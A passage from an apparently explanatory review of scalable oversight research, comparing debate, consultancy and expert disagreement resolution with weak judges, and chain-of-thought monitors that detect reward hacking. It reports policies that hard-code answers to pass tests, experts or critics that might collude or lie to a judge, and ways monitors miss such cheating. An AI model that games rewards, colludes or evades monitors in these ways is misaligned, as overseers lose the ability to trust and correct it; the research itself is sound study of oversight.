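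The researchers did not repeat this swap for the puzzles, but the critics' own verdicts allow a rough version of the same comparison. Those verdicts account for essentially all of the gain with Gemini and about four fifths of it with Opus.

It matters for safety whether the judge checks the critic's argument before accepting it. The critic here was a cooperative copy of the model under oversight. If both copies colluded to get a faulty answer accepted, a judge that adopts the critic's verdict would offer little more protection than OpenTrust, in which the judge always accepts the strong model's answer. Judges caught at most about half of the critics' unintentional mistakes, though these are only a loose substitute for deliberate deception.

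### Rebuttals and extra compute

The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the pairs that gained. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after the opening cut the text processed from about 60,000 tokens per problem to 31,000. So in the procedure that worked, the proposer answers, the critic assesses the answer once, and the judge decides. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which the study did not test.

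Debate also uses more compute than consultancy, and that alone might have improved the verdicts. According to the paper's main text, doubling the compute for consultancy does not close the gap, but the researchers tested this only on code and only with the two Qwen pairs, by comparing two independent consultants with one. A second consultant raised the larger pair's score from 0.695 to 0.717, which was not a significant change, and lowered the smaller pair's from 0.694 to 0.638. The researchers describe these runs as preliminary.

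For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's opening scored 15 points higher than consultancy while using fewer tokens (about 31,000 against 38,000), so more text can't explain the result. Neither comparison shows how well the weak judge would do if it used the extra tokens itself, for example by judging each solution several times and taking a majority vote.

### How the baseline decides the result on mathematics

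The June update added competition mathematics. In May, the researchers had left it out because its answer keys cover only the final number. In one trial debate, the critic had accepted an unproved step that happened to lead to the right result.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
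| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it read only the answer. Elasky and colleagues count this pair as a success for debate because 0.746 is 6.4 points better than consultancy. Debate avoided the damage from the consultant's speeches but didn't improve on the answer alone. For the smallest pair, debate was 3.4 points better than consultancy and 5.0 points worse than the answer alone.

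Consultancy lowered all three judges' scores on mathematics by 7 to 11 points, because fluent defences persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Even open consultancy can therefore be an easy baseline to beat. Across code, puzzles and mathematics, debate beat consultancy significantly in five of eight comparisons, and beat showing the judge only the answer by about 5 points or more in four.

Elasky and Nakasako had found the same problem in February 2026 with weaker models, including GPT-5-mini as debater and GPT-5-nano as judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In nearly every condition, showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as debate or consultancy. They concluded that any improvement over the judge's own attempt came from access to the strong model's answers, not from the arguments.

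Their worst result came from programming problems where both proposers had written faulty solutions. The judge was right in 11% of these cases after a debate and in 62% after consultancy. The researchers later traced much of this to the test set. More than half of its 1,140 tasks had a flaw such as an ambiguous description or a faulty test, so a program could follow the description and still count as wrong. These flaws explain some of the difference between the February and May results, although the models and the protocol had also changed.

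### Is macro-F1 fair, and is this still debate?

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in a comment on the update. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate automatically. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and macro-F1 penalises a judge whose verdicts are lopsided even if the verdicts are pure guesswork. If a share q of the answers is correct and a judge accepts a share p at random, its expected score is approximately:

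macro-F1 = qp / (q + p) + (1 − q)(1 − p) / (2 − q − p)

When half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random scores 0.50 and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40, although both are right half the time.

The researchers agreed that the metric has this property and calculated its effect. The larger Qwen judge accepted 79.0% of programs after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges that accepted programs at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, compared with the 14 points the researchers had observed.

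They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A judge that guesses at random scores 0, however often it says yes. The second judge in the earlier example would score 60/70 + 20/30 − 1, or 0.52. Collot (2026), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommends J for choosing between AI judges and shows that balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, ranks them identically. Debate scored significantly higher than consultancy on J in all five comparisons that had shown a gain.

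Debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, by 10.8 for Gemini and by 10.9 for Opus. The gains on mathematics were 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The direction of the results doesn't depend on the metric, but the size does. Reading "14 points" on code as 14 more correct verdicts per hundred would overstate the gain by nearly a factor of two.

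The second objection is harder to answer. Michael wrote that debate isn't adversarial if the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and that this setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", a grading model with extra steps around it. Michael thinks scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their protocol isn't adversarial and said they want to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one.

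If the protocol is just a more elaborate grader, it should be compared with other graders, and the strongest one available in each experiment was usually the critic. A cooperative protocol tested only with honest models has to be judged by its accuracy, and this one is about as accurate as the critic alone.

### Choosing answers with the judge's scores

When a judge provides rewards, its accuracy matters less than whether those rewards improve the policy's answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, a weaker open model (usually Qwen3.6-35B), read a solution with a critique and gave the probability that the solution was correct.

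The researchers then imitated training by best-of-n selection, which draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of selecting the one with rank r is:

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random pick. More selection should produce more correct answers if the judge's scores are informative, but it will favour solutions that exploit any weaknesses the judge has.

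When the judge scored solutions without a critic, selection raised the share of correct answers by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the puzzles above, but on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic prevented that fall and generally improved the results.

The researchers also optimised the critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. Overall, this made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary critic with a fixed prompt, even though competitive pressure is supposed to improve the critic in a zero-sum debate. The experiment could not have detected a small benefit, since only ten of the questions came from LiveCodeBench and heavier selection makes the estimates noisier. Stronger critiques did help on five of those ten questions, because they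 contained a worked counterexample.

A follow-up comment on the study reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while using the same number of critiques to find the harshest one added very little in most settings. This suggests that some of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging, which mainly makes a noisy score more reliable.

A rebuttal from the proposer improved results on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The critic's instructions may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic to concede, so it had to attack even correct solutions, which made the proposer's reply more useful to the judge. On the third set of questions, mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean, the rebuttal made results worse.

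Critiques and rebuttals also use tokens that the proposer could have used for thinking, which the researchers had switched off to save money. As a control, they let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking did better than debate, so extra tokens alone could explain the gain from a critic there.

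This control equalises the amount of text but not the ability of the model that assesses the solutions. In the debate conditions, Sonnet 4.6 examined each solution and passed its findings to a weaker model, which judged alone in the control. Letting the judge reason at length on LiveCodeBench improved its results without a critic, but they were still worse than with debate. The researchers attribute this gap to the critiques coming from a stronger model than the judge.

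Sonnet 4.6 never served as the judge. The researchers used open models because they needed to compute an exact probability for each of thousands of transcripts with little compute, and a commercial model would have required repeated sampling. That is a good practical reason, but the experiment still lacks an auxiliary-alone baseline, in which Sonnet 4.6 scores its own 50 solutions to each question without debate. On the two question sets where debate beat extra thinking, this baseline would show whether the critic's arguments improved the selection or whether the weak judge only needed a stronger model's opinion.

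## A protocol in which the weak judge adopts the experts' consensus

In the proposer–critic debates, the judge may often have accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, but the evidence was indirect. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a weak judge adopts the answer that two stronger models have agreed on, and found that it nearly always does. The judge was right 62.1% of the time after the two models discussed a question, compared with 49.2% after a debate. The better of the two models was right 64.6% of the time by itself.

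### How two experts settle a disagreement

The two strong models, or experts, first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points of conflict, and identifies which expert has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the point on which the disagreement depends. Each expert then keeps or changes its answer. The discussion stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives the final answer. In the comparison debates, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout.

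One question was a puzzle about making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, and the correct answer was its intermediate result, 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 initially chose 3/7, while GPT-4o chose 6. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, Claude Sonnet 4 identified that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens. It kept 3/7, GPT-4o switched to that answer, and the judge accepted it.

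The discussion can also lead both experts to the same wrong answer, if the one who was right switches to the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

### A judge with almost nothing to decide

Jiang and colleagues took questions from GPQA and SuperGPQA, two collections of graduate-level questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which was even harder for the models of the time. They kept only the questions that exactly one expert answered correctly, which left 367 cases for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 253 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In another baseline, double consultancy, the judge read a long argument from each expert, but the experts didn't read each other's.

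| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unaided | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Without a debate, the judge had to choose from all the options. After a debate, it knew which two answers the experts favoured, one of which was always right. Guessing between those two would score 50% on average, so the rise from 19.6% to 49.2% is no evidence that the judge learned anything from the arguments.

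After disagreement resolution, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, usually had only one answer to consider. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed by the end in 365 of 367 cases, and the other expert pair agreed in 242 of the 252 that ran to completion. The judge therefore had to choose between two answers in 12 of 619 cases. When the experts agreed, it adopted their answer in 363 of 365 cases with the first pair and in all 242 with the second.

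The judge could reject a consensus it distrusted, but the published accuracies imply that at least 215 of the 605 answers it adopted were wrong. It was also instructed to look for coherent reasoning and not to rely on knowledge of the subject, which makes a well-argued mistake hard to catch.

Jiang and colleagues prove that under these conditions accuracy depends mainly on the experts. Leaving out a small term for judges that pick neither expert's answer, their result is:

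accuracy ≈ (1 − ε) × P(experts agree on the right answer) + q × P(experts still disagree)

Here ε is the chance that the judge rejects a consensus, and q is the chance that it picks the right answer when the experts still disagree. The judge's ability matters only through q. If the experts still disagree in 4% of cases, replacing a judge that is always wrong in those cases with one that is always right raises accuracy by just 4 percentage points.

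The theorem assumes that the judge nearly always accepts a consensus, and the adoption rates confirm that GPT-4o-mini did. A judge that could recognise agreement traps would reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so its ability would matter a great deal.

The choice of judge mattered more in debate than in disagreement resolution. When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking debated GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% as judge and Gemma 3 4B scored 46.8%. After disagreement resolution on the same questions, they scored 77.2% and 74.3%. With the other pair of experts, the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores on each set of questions. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed it by about 3 points for the other two. A judge that can weigh arguments may do worse when the experts agree on an answer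 first.

### The better expert alone

In the notation used earlier, S(0, none) is 19.6, S(0, strong) is 64.6 and S(1, strong) is 62.1. The combined gain over the unaided judge is 42.5 points. Using the better expert's answers would have gained 45.0, so the protocol's own contribution is −2.5.

That average combines opposite results from two pairs of experts. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the protocol scored 7.9 points below Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and also below double consultancy, in which the experts did not interact. With the other pair, it scored 2.7 points above Kimi K2 Thinking alone. The next table shows the comparison by question set, averaged over the two judges and rounded to whole percentages.

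| Experts | Questions | Better expert alone | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | 64% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 65% | 76% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | SuperGPQA | 68% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Humanity's Last Exam | 61% | 61% |

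The protocol clearly beat the better expert only on GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer in 64% of cases, but discussion with GPT-4o brought the final score down to 38%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute such differences to calibration, or how well an expert's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, they treated high confidence as a probability of 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25, then averaged the squared errors, so lower scores are better. The experts scored well when they ended a turn with the right answer and badly when that answer was wrong.

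This is weaker support than it seems, because GLM-4.6 belonged to the more successful pair even though it apparently claimed high confidence nearly all the time. A model that always claimed high confidence would score (1 − 0.75)², or 0.06, when it was right and 0.75², or 0.56, when it was wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54.

The researchers also prove that the judge's accuracy is at least (1 − ε)(1 − 8β), where β is the calibration error of the worse-calibrated expert. This bound guarantees nothing once β reaches 0.125. When the published scores are weighted by how often each kind of move occurred, all four experts score between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as a model that always gave a probability of 0.5.

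### When nobody knows which expert is better

Comparing the protocol with the better expert is somewhat unfair, because identifying the better expert requires an answer key. A user with some checked questions from the same field could identify that expert in advance, but oversight is most needed where nobody can check the answers. Since exactly one expert was right on every question, the two experts' accuracies add up to 100%, and picking an expert at random would score 50% on average. For a user who can't tell which expert is better, the protocol's 62.1% is a gain of about 12 points.

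An additional experiment supports this reply. The researchers dropped cases at random until each expert was right about half the time, so that neither was more reliable. Disagreement resolution then averaged 58.8% across the 12 combinations of experts, questions and judge, and beat debate in 11 of them. The discussion itself therefore seems to have favoured the correct answer. The exception was again Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where the wrong answer usually won and accuracy was about 35%.

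*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of four different models with their best member on unfiltered questions. Each team held four rounds of discussion and then voted.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Average member alone | 67.3% | 17.6% |
| Team | 76% | 28% |
| Best member alone | 78% | 29% |
| Team told who was best on each question | 83% | 36% |

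Without knowing who was best, the teams scored within 2 points of their best member and far above the average one. When the researchers told them whom to trust on each question, they did better than any single member. That information came from the answer key, so a real team wouldn't have it, but the improvement indicates how much it helps to know which expert to believe.

The advantage over debate can also be attributed to the protocol, since the experts and judges were the same in both. But it applies only to questions that exactly one expert got right. If those made up 30 of every 100 questions, a lead of 12.9 points would mean about 4 more right answers per 100. When both experts make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more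 often.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which each expert reconsiders its answer without seeing the other's. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) included that control in tests of three small open models, using three copies of one model at a time. Discussion raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points over a majority vote on the copies' first answers. It also increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reconsidering alone. Copies of one model have less to gain from each other's answers than two different experts do, so discussion may help more in the protocol that Jiang and colleagues tested.

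### What a consensus is worth if an expert may lie

Two experts who reach the same answer separately provide more evidence than two who reach it by talking. Batra and colleagues express the difference as the number of independent voters to which three models are equivalent:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the models' successes and failures. If they are right and wrong on unrelated questions, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of discussion left them worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. A judge that reads a consensus between two experts is in much the same position, because by then they are right or wrong together.

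Models may also follow a majority that carries no information. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) gave model judges random verdicts with empty justifications, presented as the verdicts of other judges. Of the 458 verdicts the model judges then changed, 410 moved towards the random majority.

Deferring to a consensus can still be the best way for a weak judge to get right answers. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot scored higher than either they or the model did alone. On the exam questions, people may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy improves accuracy even if people can't spot the model's mistakes, but it provides less oversight as the model improves and people defer to it on more questions.

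Disagreement resolution relies on both experts trying to find the truth. As in proposer–critic debate, a judge that defers to the experts offers almost no protection if they collude. If only one expert lied, the other would be the main safeguard, and GPT-4o would be a poor one because it changed its answer in 86% of its moves. Unlike zero-sum debaters, these experts are also told to look for agreement.

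Jiang and colleagues varied how agreeable the experts were, and accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%, but neither expert had the goal of defending a falsehood. Experiments with a dishonest participant have had mixed results. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a deceptive member led groups towards a false conclusion and raised the share that reached no consensus by about 20 percentage points. Pappu and colleagues found that a saboteur did little damage to teams ranking survival equipment, probably because the other members' views diluted the bad advice. There would probably be less dilution with only two experts, since a liar would have half the votes.

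## Monitors: what they can read, what they know and how strong they are

A monitor reads another model's reasoning or actions, usually without the arguments that a debate judge receives from models trained to persuade or help it. Developers use monitors to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that works only on the tests the model has seen. The constitutional classifiers described earlier are also monitors.

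How much misbehaviour a monitor catches depends on whether it sees the monitored model's actions, its reasoning or both, whether it knows the correct answer, and how capable it is, which includes how long it thinks before deciding. Suppose a company replaces a small monitor that sees only an agent's actions with a large one that also reads the agent's reasoning, and the share of misbehaviour caught rises from 40% to 70%. These figures don't show whether the small monitor would have done just as well if it had read the reasoning.

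What a monitor can read is part of the method, while its capability comes from the auxiliary model. Giving the monitor the correct answer is harder to classify as either, because it can greatly reduce what the monitor has to work out itself.

### Reading the actions, the reasoning or both

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Bowen Baker and colleagues showed that monitors do better when they read this reasoning than when they see only the outcome.

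Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, measured the difference with the monitor held fixed. Looped models run each token through the same layers several times, which might let them do more of their thinking without writing it down. The researchers gave the models questions with and without extra information. In three tasks, this was a condition the answer should take into account, and in the other five it was a user's guess at the answer, which was always right. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, had to decide whether the model had relied on the extra information.

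A model can sometimes succeed without the extra information, so the monitor shouldn't have to flag every success. If the model passes a share p₁ of its attempts with the information and p₀ without it, the score is:

share due to the information = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = share of successes flagged / share due to the information (at most 1)

Suppose a model passes 80% of the time with the information and 20% without it. Three quarters of its successes are due to the information. A monitor that flags 60% of the successes scores 0.6/0.75, or 80%.

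The table gives the average scores for one looped model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, at its normal settings.

| What the monitor reads | Extra condition (3 tasks) | User's guess (5 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response | 86.2% | 5.7% | 35.9% |
| Reasoning | 99.4% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| Both | 99.8% | 59.6% | 74.7% |

The monitor's score doubled, a gain of 36 points, when it read the reasoning instead of the response. The monitor was the same model throughout, so its ability can't explain the gain. A smaller looped model gave almost the same three averages (33.0%, 71.0% and 73.5%).

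How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning depends heavily on what it has to detect. A correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess, so the response alone is almost useless in the five tasks that test for this. An extra condition usually leaves traces in the response, and reading the reasoning added only 13 points in that case. Some misbehaviour, such as deleting a file, may be obvious from the action itself. The researchers left out agent and programming tasks because these were too hard for the looped models available.

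The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would get 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from the monitor flagging more readily when it has more to read.

A stronger monitor would probably have made little difference, because noticing that a model mentions a user's guess doesn't take much ability. On the logic task, the researchers also tried GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol as monitors, and all three monitors gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

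The choice of policy mattered more. With the same monitor reading only the reasoning, average scores for seven other models ranged from 66% to 81%. The models differed in training and ability as well as in how openly they reasoned, so the range has no single cause. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore help less with its successor, even with the same monitor.

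### What the reasoning contains and what a monitor extracts

When a monitor misses something, the monitored model's reasoning may have contained no sign of it, or the monitor may have overlooked the sign. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities by comparing a real monitor with an ideal one that makes the best possible use of what it reads.

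Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. The researchers prove that:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who has already read the prompt. If it is zero, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading the reasoning. If it is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

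A real monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It may misread the reasoning and so wrongly predict what the policy will do, or it may misjudge whether that behaviour counts as cheating. If G measures the error in prediction and E the error in judgement, then:

ideal accuracy − real accuracy ≤ √(2(G + E))

Anwar and colleagues call G the information gap and E the elicitation error. This information gap is different from the one in the debate experiments. If G is 0.005 and E is 0.04, a real monitor could be up to 30 points less accurate than the ideal monitor. Reducing E to zero would lower that maximum to 10 points.

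A more capable monitor, or one that thinks for longer, should have a smaller E. G depends more on how well the monitor knows the particular policy, and is zero by definition when the policy monitors itself. A larger model from another developer might therefore judge cheating better but understand the policy's reasoning less well. Anwar and colleagues expect E to be the bigger problem with current models. However, the benefit of longer thinking is a prediction of their theory, which doesn't specify how many extra detections a given amount of thinking would produce.

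The theory explains why an experiment with only one monitor can mislead. A weak monitor may gain nothing from reasoning that is full of clues, and researchers might then conclude that access to reasoning is worthless. A stronger monitor could reveal the clues, but it won't help if the reasoning has none.

The theory also implies that the reasoning gives no further information to an ideal monitor that can already read the output. This follows from its assumption that the prompt and the output settle whether Y is true, as a program's code settles whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that real monitors may still benefit, because the information is easier to find in the reasoning. For example, a stated plan to hard-code an answer is easier to spot than the same trick in 200 lines of code. For this kind of misbehaviour, access to the reasoning should matter less as monitors get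 better at reading code. That doesn't apply to the looped-model tasks with a user's guess, because the output there doesn't settle whether the model relied on the guess.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tries to measure what the reasoning contains without setting a detection task. It rates legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes what is needed to reach the answer). Because the standard is a human reader, the result is a lower bound on what a better reader could learn. But Anwar and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to give the ratings, so the measure still depends partly on the ability of an added model.

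### Improving the reasoning instead of the monitor

Anwar and colleagues used the same theory to train policies whose reasoning says more about their outputs. For each prompt x, the policy produces 16 pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for an output o that followed reasoning z is:

reward = log π(o | x, z) − log [average of π(o | x, z_k) over all 16 reasonings]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the 16, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely regardless of the reasoning, the reward is zero. The calculation uses only the policy's own probabilities and needs no monitor. On programming problems, adding this reward to training raised the average coverage rating from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4, while legibility stayed close to the maximum.

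A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether more informative reasoning improves detection. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter policy that usually wrote programs to pass the visible tests and rarely showed any sign of this in its reasoning. They trained it with a version of the reward above that also limited how much its outputs could change for a given piece of reasoning. A frozen monitor read the policy's reasoning before and after this training. The final figures are averages over five training runs.

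| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Detection improved even though the monitor never changed, so a stronger monitor can't explain the gain. Nor can a greater readiness to flag, since false alarms barely rose. But the policy's behaviour also changed, and the remaining cheating programs may have been easier to catch than the original ones.

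Most of the improvement came from the policy cheating less often. Out of 100 programs, about 85 cheated without detection before the training and 17 did afterwards. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating programs, the second number would have been 26.

Without the limit on changes to the outputs, the monitor caught more of the cheating programs (54.5%) but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others. Reporting only the first figure would make this version look better.

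### Larger monitors

Researchers can see what a more capable monitor adds by giving several monitors the same text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did this with versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They trained eight policies on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. For four policies, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. For the other four, the program that checked answers also accepted any negative number. A response counted as hacking if it earned the reward only because of the loophole.

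Larger monitors did better against all eight policies, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Stronger policies were harder for the monitors to catch, which the researchers attribute to the higher quality of the policies' written reasoning.

All the policies were much smaller than the largest monitor. If detection already gets harder as policies improve in this setting, we expect a monitor weaker than its policy to do even worse.

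Wang, Joshi and colleagues then compared these monitors with a method of their own, TRACE, which uses no monitor at all. It is based on the idea that a policy with a shortcut doesn't need most of its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, made the policy answer immediately, and recorded the average reward. If R(t) is the average reward after a share t of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

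TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(t) dt

A policy that really solves the problem might earn no reward until 90% of the way through, for an area of 0.1, while one that took the answer from the prompt might earn the full reward from 10% onwards, for an area of 0.9. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the policy's average before training.

TRACE improved on the 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in programming, measured by F1, as for the judges above. The gap was especially wide in one programming test, where TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

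TRACE adds no model, so a stronger auxiliary model can't be the source of these gains. But TRACE had more access than the monitor. It could rerun the policy and look up the reward for each early answer, while the monitor got a question, a response and general instructions for spotting shortcuts. For the negative-number loophole, the monitor wasn't told that the checker accepted negative numbers. A fairer baseline would give the monitor the same early answers and rewards and let it judge the response.

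The baseline monitor may also have been too weak, because Qwen2.5 is an old model family and newer monitors can be far better. The monitor was already larger than any of the policies, and going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only slightly, which suggests that a still larger model of the same kind wouldn't have closed the gap.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for that. The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 237 numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. To label the solutions, AI models looked for the first false step in each one, and physicists separately did the same for 174. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Eight monitors looked for mistakes in the reasoning, and the table shows how they did when they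 weren't given the correct answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, and guessing gives 50%.

| Monitor | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
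| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |

Qwen2.5 72B, which is the same size and from the same family as the strongest baseline for TRACE, was barely better than guessing when looking for errors in physics, while Claude Fable 5 was 30 points better. Spotting a loophole is a different task, so the gap in the TRACE experiments might have been smaller. Still, a monitor this weak is a poor measure of what monitoring can do.

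DeepSeek V4 Flash caught more faulty solutions than any other monitor, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Kimi K3 may be better than its score suggests, since the researchers kept its thinking setting low to save money. The comparison doesn't show how much a higher setting would have helped.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

A judge or monitor that can't solve a problem may still recognise a wrong answer if someone supplies the right one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a model's ability to grade an answer is closely tied to its ability to answer the question itself. A judge may agree well with human graders overall and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer.

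An average can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions. It agrees with experts on 95% of those 80, but on only 60% of the other 20, which is not much better than a coin toss. Its overall agreement is still 88%.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, the small Qwen2.5 7B agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. Knowledge can therefore outweigh a large difference in capability. But the two judges had references of different quality, so the comparison doesn't show that capability stops mattering when both have good ones.

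References also help on tasks that have no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open judges and found larger relative gains for those that had struggled without a reference. Qwen2.5 72B improved from 79.4% to 84.6%. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt. Two existing prompts that included a reference averaged 74.0% and 74.8% across the judges, only slightly above the 72.3% for a prompt without one, while the researchers' own prompts did significantly better.

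When a reference helps a weak judge, the source of the gain depends on who wrote the reference. If a strong model wrote it, the judge is relying on that model's ability, and the study needs a baseline that tests the strong model alone. If an expert wrote it, the gain comes from human work, which is expensive and may be unavailable for problems that no person can solve. In either case, good results with a reference don't show that the judge could do the job without one.

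### Checking the answer or checking the argument

Yeadon and colleagues tested how giving monitors the correct answer affects their ability to find errors in reasoning. Average balanced accuracy across eight monitors rose from 63.7% without the answer to 71.2% when the answer was labelled as unverified, and to 79.6% when it was labelled as known to be correct. In the last case, the prompt also included a warning that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

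This looks like a gain of 16 points in the ability to check reasoning. But the answer alone does better than the monitors did with its help. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error on the way. Consider a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the correct one:

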